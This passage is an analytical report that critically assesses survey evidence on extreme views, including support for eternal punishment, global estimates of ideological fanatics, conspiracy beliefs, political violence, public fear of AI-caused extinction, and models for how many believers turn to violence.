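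In the American Prolific sample, 39% were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% in the American Positly sample, which is much closer to what representative surveys find. If religious Americans support hell more than others do, a Prolific sample will understate support in the country as a whole. None of the six samples is representative, and in Pakistan or China, people who take paid online surveys may be especially unlike the general population.

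Translation may also have affected the results, because words like "evil" and "deserving" may be stronger in one language than in another, even though the researchers worked with professional translators. A devout Muslim or Christian may also read the first statement as a question about whether hell is just, since they believe hell already exists and doesn't need to be built. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other two statements don't mention hell and produced similar results. The results also don't closely follow how religious each country is. China and the UK are both mostly atheist or agnostic, but China's results are relatively high and the UK's are relatively low.

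The US and UK figures are the most useful for planning because the answers there are the most consistent and many of the leading AI companies are American. A cautious team might estimate that 4 to 14% of adults in these countries would endorse endless torment for a sizeable number of people. The lower figure is right only if everyone the researchers removed rejects the idea, which is very unlikely. Even 4% of American adults is about 10 million people.

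### What agreement shows about a person

Someone who ticks "agree" may only be expressing disgust. Althaus and co-authors suggest that hurried respondents might read the question as asking whether they approve of evil people, and answer that they strongly disapprove. Others may want hell as a deterrent, hoping that the threat would make everyone behave and hell would stay empty. People with that hope don't think suffering is good in itself, although the statement does mention punishment.

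A person can also wish vividly for revenge but firmly refuse to carry it out. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of keeping Hitler alive in endless agony, but he is adamant that he would never want to act on it. He might well agree with one of the three statements on a bad day, but he would be unlikely to meet the full rule because his fantasy concerns one man.

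There is a further reason to think that religious respondents who agreed might change their answers after a minute's thought. Christianity and Islam reserve the judgment of souls for God, so most believers would see a man-made hell as blasphemy. The authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed one. Many Christians also believe that God will eventually redeem everyone, or that the damned will cease to exist instead of suffering forever.

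The authors concede that answers to abstract hypotheticals are unreliable, and they hope respondents wouldn't act on theirs. But they argue that powerful AI could narrow the gap between stating a wish and acting on it. If a system asks what someone wants and then delivers it, carrying out a wish may take no more effort than answering a survey. They compare this with the crew of the *Enola Gay*, who probably couldn't have killed the civilians of Hiroshima by hand but could bear to drop the bomb.

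The comparison is persuasive about effort and distance, but the bomber crew had orders, a war and a whole state behind them. The crew also knew that the bomb was real, as a person who told an AI system to torture millions of people would know that the torture was real. Many people who casually click "agree" would presumably stop at that point, and the developer may have trained the system to refuse. So the argument is a reason not to dismiss the survey just because saying something is easier than doing it, but the figures still don't predict what people would do.

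The survey is fairly good evidence of how people might respond to a petition or an opinion poll on punishing criminals with AI, where agreeing requires as little of them as it did in the survey. It is much weaker evidence of who would try to build a hell. A cheap next step would be to interview people who met the full rule, describe in detail what they had endorsed, and see how many still wanted it.

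### Sadism and fanaticism

People who agreed more strongly that hell should be created also tended to score higher on a standard measure of sadism, with a correlation of 0.25. The measure was chosen because it has no questions about people deserving to suffer. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means that people rank in exactly the same order on both measures.

A correlation of 0.25 is modest. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 31% of the most sadistic fifth of people would also be in the fifth who are keenest on hell, compared with 20% if the traits were unrelated. About 69% of those keenest on hell would come from the less sadistic four-fifths, so screening people for sadism would miss most of those who want eternal punishment.

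The correlations with fanaticism were somewhat higher, at 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was with the statement that society should ensure that the respondent's core beliefs "are always adhered to without exception", whatever other people think. Other statements were about doing more for one's religion than its other followers would, and about some texts, people or traditions always being right. Wanting hell created also correlated at 0.21 with statements that dehumanise others. Althaus and co-authors conclude that fanatics and malevolent people are more likely to endorse extreme punishment.

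They may be right, but at least two other things could produce such numbers. People who tend to agree with any statement will agree both that hell should be created and that their group deserves more respect. Differences between countries can also look like differences between people. If 20% of people in one half of a sample agree with each of two statements, and 55% do in the other half, the combined sample will show a correlation of about 0.13 even if the two answers are unrelated within each half. That is a third to a half the size of the reported correlations. The correlations would be more convincing if they held within each country, and if some statements were worded in the opposite direction.

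### Half a billion fanatics, or a billion

The estimate of 500 million to 1 billion ideological fanatics draws on other people's surveys and combines four groups: 200 to 250 million Christians, around 400 million Muslims, 50 to 400 million extreme ethno-nationalists, and 5 to 50 million communists and others on the far left. These figures add up to between 655 million and 1.1 billion, and the final estimate is lower to allow for people who belong to more than one group.

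That allowance explains the upper end of the range but not the lower end. Hardly anyone is both a Christian and a Muslim fanatic, so those two groups alone come to at least 600 million, whatever the overlap elsewhere. The lower figure of 500 million must therefore also allow for some of the group figures being too high. That is reasonable given the data, though the paper doesn't state this explicitly.

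No global survey measures all three traits that Althaus and co-authors use to define fanaticism, so they use support for ideological violence as a stand-in. They argue that people must already be confident that a group deserves punishment before they endorse violence against it. This is often true, but some people endorse violence reluctantly, or because their community expects them to, and would change their minds if given a reason. The "Bayesian Nazi" in their paper, who is open to evidence, would count as a fanatic on this measure even though he doesn't meet their definition.

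They also apply the stand-in unevenly. They do use it for African Christians, extrapolating from a Pew survey of 19 countries from 2008 and 2009 that roughly 15% of Africa's 700 million Christians, or about 100 million people, think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. For American Christians, they cite a 2023 survey in which about 20% of adults agreed that God has called Christians to "exercise dominion over all areas of American society". That is a strong claim about who should rule, but it doesn't mention violence. They cite no survey for the rest of the 200 to 250 million, who are Christians in other places.

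The 700 million African Christians also appear to include children, whom pollsters don't interview. If half of the 700 million are adults, the same 15% comes to about 50 million people.

The total depends heavily on which question a researcher uses as the test of fanaticism. The table shows how the total changes when the Muslim figure varies and the figures for the other three groups stay the same. The two rows on the 9/11 attacks apply Gallup percentages to today's two billion Muslims.

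| What counts as fanatical among Muslims | Number of Muslims | Total for all four groups, before overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the 9/11 attacks completely justified (7%) | 140 million | 395–840 million |
| Calling suicide bombing in defence of Islam sometimes or often justified | 150 million | 405–850 million |
| Supporting the death penalty for leaving Islam | 350 million | 605 million–1.05 billion |
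| The authors' figure | 400 million | 655 million–1.1 billion |
| Calling the 9/11 attacks at least partly justified (about 37%) | 740 million | 995 million–1.44 billion |

This choice changes the total by 600 million people, which is more than the gap between the low and high ends of the authors' range. None of the rows is clearly right. Someone who calls the attacks partly justified may only mean that American policy provoked them, and someone who supports a death penalty for apostasy may think of it as ordinary criminal law in their country.

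The ethno-nationalist figure adds the most uncertainty to the total, since its high and low ends are 350 million people apart. The authors found hardly any surveys that ask clearly about support for ethnic cleansing or similar acts. They mention that 40 million Americans agreed that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country, but rightly set this aside because many respondents may have been thinking of war against a foreign enemy.

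Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that their survey data are usually 10 to 20 years old. Gallup conducted the interviews behind the 9/11 figures between 2001 and 2007, and the Pew survey on apostasy dates from 2013, when nobody now under 30 was an adult. Support for violence may have risen or fallen considerably since then.

As a cross-check, they offer Gallup data from 2008 to 2010, which imply that about 760 million adults thought it was sometimes justified for individuals or small groups to target and kill civilians. This falls in the middle of their range, but it is weak confirmation. The Gallup question covers killing for any reason, not just ideological ones, and the data are just as old. Respondents can also make the same mistakes. With nearly six billion adults in the world, each percentage point of people who misread such a question or tick the wrong box wrongly adds more than 50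 million people to the count of fanatics.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the authors' own survey. They say that endorsing extreme eternal punishment is arguably fanatical by definition, and at least 19% of their Chinese respondents met the full criteria for creating hell. If that share held for China's roughly 1.1 billion adults, the country would have more than 200 million fanatics by this definition. For China, the global estimate includes only perhaps 5 to 25 million committed communists and an unknown number of ethno-nationalists. The simplest explanation is that many people who endorse endless torment in a survey aren't fanatics in any other respect, though the authors take the result as a sign that such attitudes may be surprisingly common in China.

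The safest reading is that hundreds of millions of people have at some point told an interviewer that killing for a cause can be justified, which is enough to reject the claim that such views are rare worldwide. The estimate is too rough to show whether fanaticism is growing, and it doesn't measure how many fanatics work on or around advanced AI.

### Extinction and replacement by AI

These figures don't measure how many people would welcome human extinction or be content for AI to replace humanity. Wanting the wicked to suffer forever may conflict with wanting extinction, because the wicked would have to go on existing.

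The closest *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* comes to a prevalence figure is a remark that there are almost certainly fewer than 1,000 radical negative utilitarians on Earth. Negative utilitarians hold that reducing suffering matters most, and some radical ones might prefer a world with nobody left to suffer. But this is a guess about the size of one small school of thought, and people can wish for human extinction or replacement for other reasons, such as despair or admiration for machines. The team should therefore record the prevalence of these wishes as unknown rather than low.

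A useful survey would have to separate outcomes that people judge very differently. Humanity could die out because people choose to have no children, gradually give way to AI systems it admires, or be killed by AI systems. A single question about AI "replacing humans" would mix these outcomes, and many respondents would probably think it was about jobs. The survey would also need separate questions about what people want and what they expect, since someone who thinks extinction is likely may be terrified of it.

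A survey of the public would include few or none of the people who build AI, so the team would need a separate survey of AI researchers. A few careless answers could distort its results. Researchers who like the idea of replacement might also be more willing than their colleagues to answer, or less willing if they thought their employer could identify them.

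## Judging whether an extreme view has spread

The colleague's argument depends on a view staying rare, so the team needs to know whether measured support is rising or falling, as well as how high it is. Suppose support for an extreme view is about 10% in one survey and about 12% in a repeat two years later. The view may have gained believers, or people who already held it may have become more willing to say so. The pollster may also have changed the question or reached different people.

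### What a rising figure can mean

The formula for correcting a survey shows that a planner could easily confuse these explanations. In this invented example, changing only the true prevalence, the sensitivity or the false positive rate produces almost the same rise in the survey result.

| What happened | True prevalence | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Observed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
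| First survey | 10% | 60% | 4% | 9.6% |
| More people hold the view | 15% | 60% | 4% | 12.4% |
| Holders are more candid | 10% | 90% | 4% | 12.6% |
| More respondents are careless | 10% | 60% | 7% | 12.3% |

Chance could explain nearly as much. With 1,000 respondents in each survey, the two results can easily differ by up to 2.7 points even if public opinion hasn't changed.

A changed question is the easiest explanation to test. The pollster can keep the wording, answer options and question order the same, or give the old wording to a random half of the new sample and compare the halves. To test for a change in who answers, the pollster can repeat some questions whose true answers can't have changed. If the share of people who claim to have a submarine licence has also risen by three points, the rise in support for the extreme view probably comes from careless answers.

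It is much harder to tell whether more people hold the view or more are willing to admit it. Researchers can ask the question in both years, both directly and through a list experiment, which hides individual answers. If the direct figure rises and the indirect one doesn't, people who hold the view have become more open about it. But a list experiment needs tens of thousands of people to detect a change of a few percentage points. Following the same people over time rules out a change of sample, but someone who moves from "disagree" to "agree" may have changed their mind or may just have stopped hiding their view.

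The team would respond differently to a rise in the number of believers than to existing believers speaking more openly. If more people hold the view, more might act on it. Speaking openly helps existing believers find each other and recruit, so it counts as mainstreaming even if it converts nobody.

### Conspiracy beliefs

The best-known evidence of spread concerns QAnon, whose followers believe that a government insider sent secret messages about Donald Trump's battle against a sex-trafficking "deep state". PRRI measures belief in QAnon indirectly, by asking people whether they agree that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, the media and finance, that a coming storm will sweep away the elites, and that true patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country. It then combines the answers into one score. By this measure, the share of Americans who believe in QAnon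 rose from 14% in March 2021 to 18% a year later (PRRI, *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021*, 2022) and 19% in 2024 (PRRI, 2024).

The questions stayed the same, and a five-point rise would be more than chance in surveys of 1,000 people or more. What spread is less clear, because one of the three statements is about political violence in general, and someone could agree with all three without having heard of QAnon. In the first year, the share who completely rejected the statements also fell from 40% to 30%, a much larger change than the rise in belief. Most of that change went into the middle group of doubters, which grew from 46% to 53%.

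A more direct question produced a much lower figure and no clear rise. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) asked Americans whether they were believers in QAnon. 5% said yes in August 2019 and 6% in May 2021, a difference that could easily be chance. Average feelings towards the movement cooled from 21 to 16 on a scale of 0 to 100. This doesn't contradict PRRI's trend, because PRRI's series began only two months before this one ended. But in the spring of 2021 this question found 6% and PRRI's found 14%, so the two were measuring different groups of people.

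QAnon was a small part of that paper, which is the most thorough test so far of the common belief that conspiracy theories are spreading. The researchers searched an archive of American polls and earlier studies for old questions about conspiracy theories, and asked new samples 37 of them in the same words. The oldest, about the assassination of President Kennedy, dated from 1966. Agreement rose significantly for six theories, fell for 15 and showed no significant change for 16. On average, agreement fell by almost four points.

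They found much the same in six European countries, where they compared answers about up to six theories in 2016 and 2018. Only one of the 35 comparisons showed a significant rise (Holocaust denial in Sweden, from 1% to 3%), while seven showed a fall. They also measured Americans' general readiness to see plots behind events in eight surveys between 2012 and 2021. It rose slightly from 2012 to 2016 and then fell to its 2012 level or below, so a researcher who stopped in 2016 would have reported an increase.

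The paper's conclusion says that 13 of 52 theories gained believers, but its results show one rise in Sweden and seven in the United States, including one for misinformation about Covid deaths. The verdict would be the same with either count.

A more important weakness is that pollsters tend to ask about a theory when it is in the news. In 1995, the year of O.J. Simpson's murder trial, 34% of Americans thought the police had conspired to frame him, and in 2021 11% did. A fall like that is weak evidence that people have become less inclined to believe in plots, because new theories may have replaced old ones. Uscinski and colleagues checked for this and found that theories pollsters first asked about more recently had started with less support. That partly answers the objection, though pollsters may also have become more willing to ask about obscure theories.

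The results are also less reassuring for the rare beliefs that concern the team. Only eight of the 37 theories started with 15% support or less. Support rose for three of those eight and fell for one, whereas it rose for three of the other 29 and fell for 14. For example, belief that the government faked the Moon landings rose from 6% in 1995 to 10% in 2021. However, the later surveys all used online opt-in panels, which tend to exaggerate rare views and did not exist for the 1995 poll, so the change of method may have produced some of these rises.

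The comparisons also vary a lot in length. Fifteen of the 37 cover less than two years, and none goes beyond May 2021. The paper is good evidence against a general wave of conspiracy belief, but it provides little evidence about any particular extreme view, because most of the theories don't endorse harming anyone.

Later research partly fills the gap in time. Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, asked 498 Australians and New Zealanders about ten theories every month from March to September 2021. Average agreement barely moved. Even at the upper end of the estimated trend, it would take more than ten years to rise by one point on a five-point scale. The exception was the theory that China created Covid-19 as a weapon, for which agreement rose by about 0.19 points between May and June. Most individuals' views were also very steady,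 and differences between people accounted for about 91% of the variation in overall scores. People who dropped out tended to believe the theories less than those who stayed, but this matters less than it would in surveys of different people each time, because the method compares each person with themselves. Six months is still too short to rule out a slow rise.

The Carsey School at the University of New Hampshire repeated seven questions from 2021 in a survey of 1,134 Americans in the spring of 2025. Three were about conspiracy theories and four were about scientific facts. Among the conspiracy theories, only belief in a Moon-landing hoax rose significantly. Agreement fell for three of the scientific facts, including the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. The changes were between five and eight points. The author suggests that they may reflect growing conspiracy thinking and distrust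 of science, and asks others to repeat the survey.

The item about the Sun gives a reason for doubt, because several per cent of Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds about the Earth's orbit in four years. An increase in inattentive respondents would lower agreement with true statements and raise it for rare false ones, which is roughly what happened. The researchers removed people who answered too fast or gave the same answer throughout, so inattention can't fully explain the changes unless these checks missed many inattentive respondents. The survey is therefore weak evidence of a rise.

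In December 2021, an AP-NORC poll asked about the claim that elites are replacing native populations. About a third of American adults agreed that a group of people was trying to replace native-born Americans with immigrants for electoral gain. That makes it a common view, but one poll can't show whether it spread. Some respondents may have meant only that politicians hope immigrants will vote for them, which requires no secret plan. The closest question that Uscinski and colleagues repeated in their European surveys was whether the government hides the true number of immigrants. Belief in that didn't rise significantly in any of the six countries, but the surveys were only two years apart.

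Longer records also don't show a rise in conspiracy belief. Joseph Uscinski and Joseph Parent read more than 100,000 letters to two American newspapers from 1890 to 2010. According to The Conversation, the share about conspiracies fell until the 1960s and has been steady since. Editors chose which letters to print, so the trend may partly reflect their tastes. Knight (2024) points out that up to 30% of Americans came to believe someone had planned the pandemic, whereas in the 1990s three-quarters believed in a conspiracy to kill Kennedy.

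Believers could become more dangerous even if their number stays the same. The Fulcrum, an American news site, reports that the link between conspiracy belief and support for political violence grew stronger between 2012 and 2022. Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024), in *The relationship between conspiracy theory beliefs and political violence*, found that this link tends to be stronger for fringe theories, held by small groups of similar people, than for popular ones. When a fringe theory spreads, the newcomers may therefore be milder than the original believers, and the number who support violence may grow more slowly than the total. This is a guess, because the study compared different theories rather than following one as it grew.

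### Support for political violence

The statement that patriots may have to resort to violence is useful by itself because PRRI has polled Americans on it 15 times since March 2021. In December 2025, 20% agreed. According to PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), agreement has been stable apart from a peak of 23% in 2023.

Another poll seems to show a sharp increase. Montanaro (2025), in *Agreement that political violence may be necessary to right the country grows*, reports an NPR/PBS News/Marist survey in which 30% said Americans may have to resort to violence to get the country back on track, up from 19% in April 2024. The figure rose from 12% to 28% among Democrats and from 28% to 31% among Republicans.

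The wording probably isn't the main reason the polls disagree. Karlyn Bowman, a polling analyst, suggested to PolitiFact that "patriot" sounds conservative and may have raised Republican support in PRRI's polls. In December 2025, PRRI tested this by also asking a version that said "everyday Americans". That version got 21%, and results within each party did not differ significantly between the two wordings. The test can't show how Republicans understood "patriot" in 2021, but the new wording is very similar to Marist's, and the two pollsters' figures are still nine points apart.

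Timing may matter more. Marist's poll came out three weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and PBS News notes that it also followed the killing of a Minnesota legislator and her husband in June. Such news may temporarily change how people answer a general question about violence. But PRRI also ran a survey in September 2025, in which only 12% of Democrats agreed, so the news can't be the whole explanation either. Until Marist repeats its question in a quieter month, the team can't explain well why one series shows a large rise and the other doesn't.

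PRRI's total was stable, but support within each party changed considerably. In August 2021, when Joe Biden was president, 35% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats agreed. In December 2025, under Trump, 19% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats did. Other polls from late 2025 found more support among Democrats than Republicans. In a Marquette University poll taken days after Kirk's death, 15% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans said that violence for political goals was justified. People seem to become more open to violence when the other party holds power. If so, a rise on one side is likely to reverse after an election, although PRRI's data cover only one change of president.

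People who reject violence have also become less likely to reject it completely. The share who completely disagreed with PRRI's statement fell from 57% in December 2022 to 49% in September 2025 and 41% in December 2025. Most of that decline was offset by a rise in "mostly disagree", from 24% in the combined 2021 surveys reported in PRRI's *The Persistence of QAnon in the Post-Trump Era* (2022) to about 36% in December 2025.

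This could be an early stage of mainstreaming, in which people stop treating a view as unthinkable before they start to agree with it. Or people may now find it easier to admit doubts they always had. The eight-point fall in three months is suspiciously fast, and the December survey included several other questions about violence, which may have affected the answers if they came first. Repeating the question in an ordinary survey would help settle whether they did.

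Among adults under 30, agreement was 17% in March 2021, 25% in the autumn of 2023 and 27% in December 2025. PRRI calls this relatively stable with two peaks, but that description is generous because the latest reading is also the highest. A return to about 17% in the next reading would support PRRI's description.

The Polarization Research Lab has asked 1,000 people a week about violent political crimes since September 2022, and More in Common reports that support has consistently been very low. A weekly series is much better than two polls taken far apart for distinguishing a lasting rise from a reaction to the news. Answers to general questions about violence suggest that tolerance for the idea may have grown in some groups, but answers about specific crimes suggest that support for serious violence hasn't grown.

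### How a hidden view comes into the open

A view can become much more visible without changing anyone's mind. Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin demonstrated this in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Two weeks before the 2016 presidential election, they recruited people online in eight states where Trump was practically certain to win, and offered to donate money to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. Some participants expected their choice to stay completely private, while others learned that a member of the research team might contact them to discuss it.

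Of the participants who were told nothing about Trump's local popularity, 54% accepted the donation in private but only 34% did when their choice might become known. Among participants told that Trump was certain to win their state, the gap between private and public choices disappeared because people became more willing to accept in public. When the researchers repeated the experiment just after Trump's victory, the gap had also disappeared among people who received no such information.

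Before the signal, a pollster asking in public would have found only about 63% of the people who accepted in private (34 divided by 54). After it, the pollster would have found nearly all of them and reported a surge in anti-immigrant feeling that hadn't happened. A second experiment found that people judged someone less harshly for such a donation if the person came from a place where the view was popular. This helps explain why openness can spread, since each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next.

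Donating to a legal campaign group is very far from wanting enemies tortured, and the study covered only a few weeks. The mechanism also works only if enough people already hold the view in private. If hardly anyone does, a signal of popular support will lead few people to express it. There may be enough such people in the case of endless punishment, since anonymous surveys already find a noticeable minority who support it. The interviews that Bolet and Foos studied could have signalled popular support, because listeners came away thinking that more of their compatriots agreed with the activist.

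Leaders can change the opinions people state as well as reveal what they already think. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some Republicans that Trump supported a conservative policy and others that he supported a liberal one. Both groups moved towards the position they thought he held, especially people who knew little about politics. Since similar people moved in opposite directions, his supposed position influenced the opinions they stated. But the study used ordinary policies, such as the minimum wage, and people may follow a leader less readily when the proposal is cruel.

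Polls can't establish this influence as clearly. In its 2024 survey, PRRI classified 32% of Republicans who liked Trump as QAnon believers, compared with 7% of those who didn't. His endorsement may have made the beliefs more acceptable, but people who already held them may also have been drawn to him. Similarly, 67% of Americans told PRRI that leaders who fail to condemn their followers' violent rhetoric contribute a lot to violence, but the number of people who believe this doesn't establish whether it's true.

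Online recommendation is the mechanism people blame most often, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the Carsey School's survey, people who would look up science on social media were about three times as likely as others to believe each of six conspiracy theories. The difference remained after the author adjusted for age, education and politics. He describes how a person who clicks on one video about government-made hurricanes may be shown more. But people who already believe such theories may prefer to look for them on social media.

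Experiments have found less. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) had almost 9,000 people use a video site whose recommendations the researchers controlled. Slanted recommendations changed what people chose to watch but had little detectable effect on their policy opinions. This fits with findings that very few of YouTube's recommendations lead to extremist channels and that American conspiracy beliefs did not rise overall as social media grew. A short experiment can't rule out an effect from years of viewing, or a strong effect on a few people. The second possibility is more worrying when a danger needs only a few people.

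### How fast a low figure can go out of date

In May 1928, the Nazi party won 2.6% of the vote in Germany's national election. It won 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, about 14 times its share four years earlier. A planner who measured support only every four years would have seen a party that hardly mattered become the largest in parliament between one measurement and the next.

Earlier results would have made the planner more confident. The list that Nazis supported in May 1924 won 6.5%, and its successor won 3% that December, so in 1928 the movement seemed to be dying. The Depression then changed the conditions that had kept it small. Many of its new voters probably cared more about unemployment than about Nazi ideas, so the vote shares overstate how fast the ideology gained believers. But they measured how close the party was to power, which mattered most at the time.

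The number of supporters again became a poor guide at the end of the Nazis' rise, because a view can win backing from people in power while it is losing supporters. The Nazis' vote share fell to 33.1% in November 1932, but conservative politicians made Hitler chancellor less than three months later.

The example is striking partly because people remember the movements that grew. The Reich Party of the German Middle Class won 4.5% of the vote in 1928, well ahead of the Nazis, but fell to 0.4% in July 1932, and hardly anyone now cites it as a warning about small parties. To learn how often rare views spread, a researcher has to list all the rare views held at some date, before knowing which ones spread, and then track what happened to each.

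Uscinski and colleagues' 37 American survey questions are better evidence of how often rare views spread than a list of famous disasters is. Support for none of those beliefs doubled, and the largest rise was ten percentage points. But only the eight beliefs that started at 15% or less are much use to the team for judging rare views. Even if those eight were a fair sample, seeing none of them double would be compatible with up to about 31% of such views doubling over a similar period. They aren't a fair sample, since pollsters had already found them interesting enough to ask about, and a belief about fluoride has no party organisation behind it. The team can conclude that rare beliefs don't normally grow explosively, but it can't usefully estimate how often they do.

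### Belief that AI could destroy humanity

Some views that spread from the fringe into ordinary conversation don't endorse harming anyone. One example is the view that AI could escape human control, which at worst would mean extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News, describes this risk as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a pressing concern.

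Experts seem mainly to have become more open about their views. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each time, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

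The median therefore didn't move between 2016 and 2023, while public discussion changed a great deal. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a short statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of them may have been stating in public a view they already held, once it was clear that respected colleagues agreed. But a steady median is only rough evidence of steady belief. People tend to round small probabilities to 5%, most of the people invited to take the surveys didn't answer, and the field grew and changed between surveys. The surveys are also old now, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

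The public is more alarmed than that. Politico and the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% headline figure that Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* took from Politico's own account. On both the right and the left, 17% chose "almost certainly", although people on the left were more likely to see a significant risk (26% against 17%).

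The poll came just as current and former Anthropic employees were publicly warning that AI could kill everyone, so part of the 63% may be a reaction to that week's news. A single poll also can't show a rise, and comparing this one with others is risky because the questions differ. Android Central, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* report results from three other pollsters, each of which asked a different question.

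| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI | 33% |

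Differences between the questions explain most of the swings in these polls, where the fear appears to halve within eight months, more than double over the summer and then halve again. Respondents agree much more readily that there is a moderate risk than that extinction is likely, and the 37% in Politico's poll who saw a significant risk or near-certainty are close to the 33% in the ABC poll who saw a high risk. The ABC figure comes from a probability panel, so careless opt-in respondents can't have produced it. These results are enough to say that the belief is common among the American public and no longer a fringe view. How fast it became common is uncertain without a poll that repeats the same question.

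Common beliefs can also be shallow. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Jain's title says these voters don't care, but they may think nothing can be done, or may have ticked "likely" without much thought.

This belief isn't extreme, and its popularity doesn't settle whether it is true. The polls would look the same whether the public was overreacting to a bad month of news or catching up with a danger that some specialists saw years ago. In Politico's survey, 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced models and 31% wanted it to continue, which is an ordinary disagreement about policy. A team that treated every fast-growing view about AI as a threat would have to count a view held by nearly half the country.

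## Judging how many believers would act

Most people who tell a pollster that violence can be acceptable never attack anyone. Maese and Ritter, in *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S*, report a Gallup survey in which 16% of Americans said it is "sometimes OK" to use violence for a political goal. That would be about 42 million adults, and if 1,000 of them carried out a political attack in a year, they would make up one in 42,000 of the group.

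The team would therefore be badly wrong to treat a poll as a forecast of attacks. It could also be wrong to assume that a view with no movement behind it is harmless. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", belonged to no organisation, yet he kept up a bombing campaign against modern technology for nearly 20 years.

### Opinion and action

In 2017 the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko proposed separating radical opinion from radical action, and drew each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom, then people who sympathise with it, then people who think it justifies violence, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to commit violence. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists who attack civilians.

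People can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Someone may approve of violence all their life but never act, because they are afraid or lack the opportunity. Others join an armed group because a friend is in it, or for revenge, status or excitement, and adopt the ideology later. If McCauley and Moskalenko are right, an opinion survey will count many people who will never attack anyone and miss some who will.

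American surveys partly support them. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* compares the same people's answers in 2024 and 2025. The share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives rose from 32.3% to 35.6%. (The 26.2% reported for 2024 covered only 17 objectives.) The share who were highly willing to commit violence themselves didn't change. PsyPost's *MAGA Republicans are more likely to justify political violence, study finds* reports that supporters of the "Make America Great Again" movement were more likely than others to call political violence justified, but generally no more willing to take part in it.

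Both results have the same weakness because they measure willingness by what people tell a pollster. They distinguish "this is justified" from "I would do it", but both answers belong on the opinion pyramid. A better test would compare people's answers with what they later did, but attackers are too rare for that. If there were 1,000 attackers among 260 million adults, a panel of 8,000 people would probably include none.

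Other findings suggest that beliefs and action are not fully separate. According to *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States*, racism, antisemitism, hostile sexism and four other kinds of hostility are each associated with both support for political violence and willingness to commit it. Careless answers could produce some of that link, but it would be surprising if attitudes made no difference. Even if a view makes its holders many times more likely to attack someone, nearly all of them may still never do so.

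### From believers to attackers

A planner can put the two parts together in one formula:

expected attackers = population × prevalence × rate of action.

The rate of action is the share of believers who attack someone in a given period. If 1% of America's 260 million adults support violence against AI developers, and one in a million of these supporters acts on it each year, the formula gives 260 million × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 2.6 attackers a year. Both the 1% and the one in a million are invented. The first is somewhat below the support for partisan murder in careful surveys, and the second was chosen to give a believable total.

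The team can't work out both the number of supporters and the share who would act from past attacks, because the number of attackers depends only on the product of the two. Two or three attackers a year would fit 2.6 million supporters if one in a million acted each year, or 260,000 supporters if the rate were ten times as high. The team needs to know which is true, because a campaign to change minds might make sense in one case and a search for a few dangerous people in the other.

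The formula also leaves out attackers who wouldn't have endorsed violence in a survey. Suppose people outside the 1% act at a rate of one in 50 million a year. Supporters are then 50 times as likely to attack, but everyone else is such a large group that it adds about 5.1 attackers a year to the supporters' 2.6. If the number of supporters doubled, the total would rise by only about a third, from 7.7 to 10.3.

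Even among supporters, doubling a view's prevalence doubles the number of attackers only if the new supporters are as committed as the existing ones. The table shows how much the number of attackers depends on who the new supporters are. It leaves out attackers from outside the group.

| What happens | Supporters | Rate per million each year | Expected attackers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.6 million | 1 | 2.6 |
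| Support doubles, newcomers equally committed | 5.2 million | 1 | 5.2 |
| Support doubles, newcomers a tenth as likely to act | 5.2 million | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| The same, but everyone's rate of action also doubles | 5.2 million | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Support doubles because the whole population becomes angrier | 5.2 million | 2.3 | 12 |

The third row is reassuring, and it is plausible when a view becomes fashionable and people adopt it casually. The last row assumes that hostility to AI developers follows a bell curve, that the most hostile 1% support violence, and that a tiny fraction at the far end commit it. If everyone becomes slightly more hostile, enough to double the number who support violence, the number who commit it more than quadruples. Nobody knows whether hostility follows a bell curve that far out, so the figure of 12 is only an illustration. Still, if support doubles, there could be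 almost no extra attackers or several times as many.

The finding that approval rose while willingness didn't seems to favour the third row, but only weakly. If the whole curve had shifted enough to raise approval from 32.3% to 35.6%, a willingness of 1% would have risen to about 1.3%, a change that could easily go undetected in a survey of about 8,000 people.

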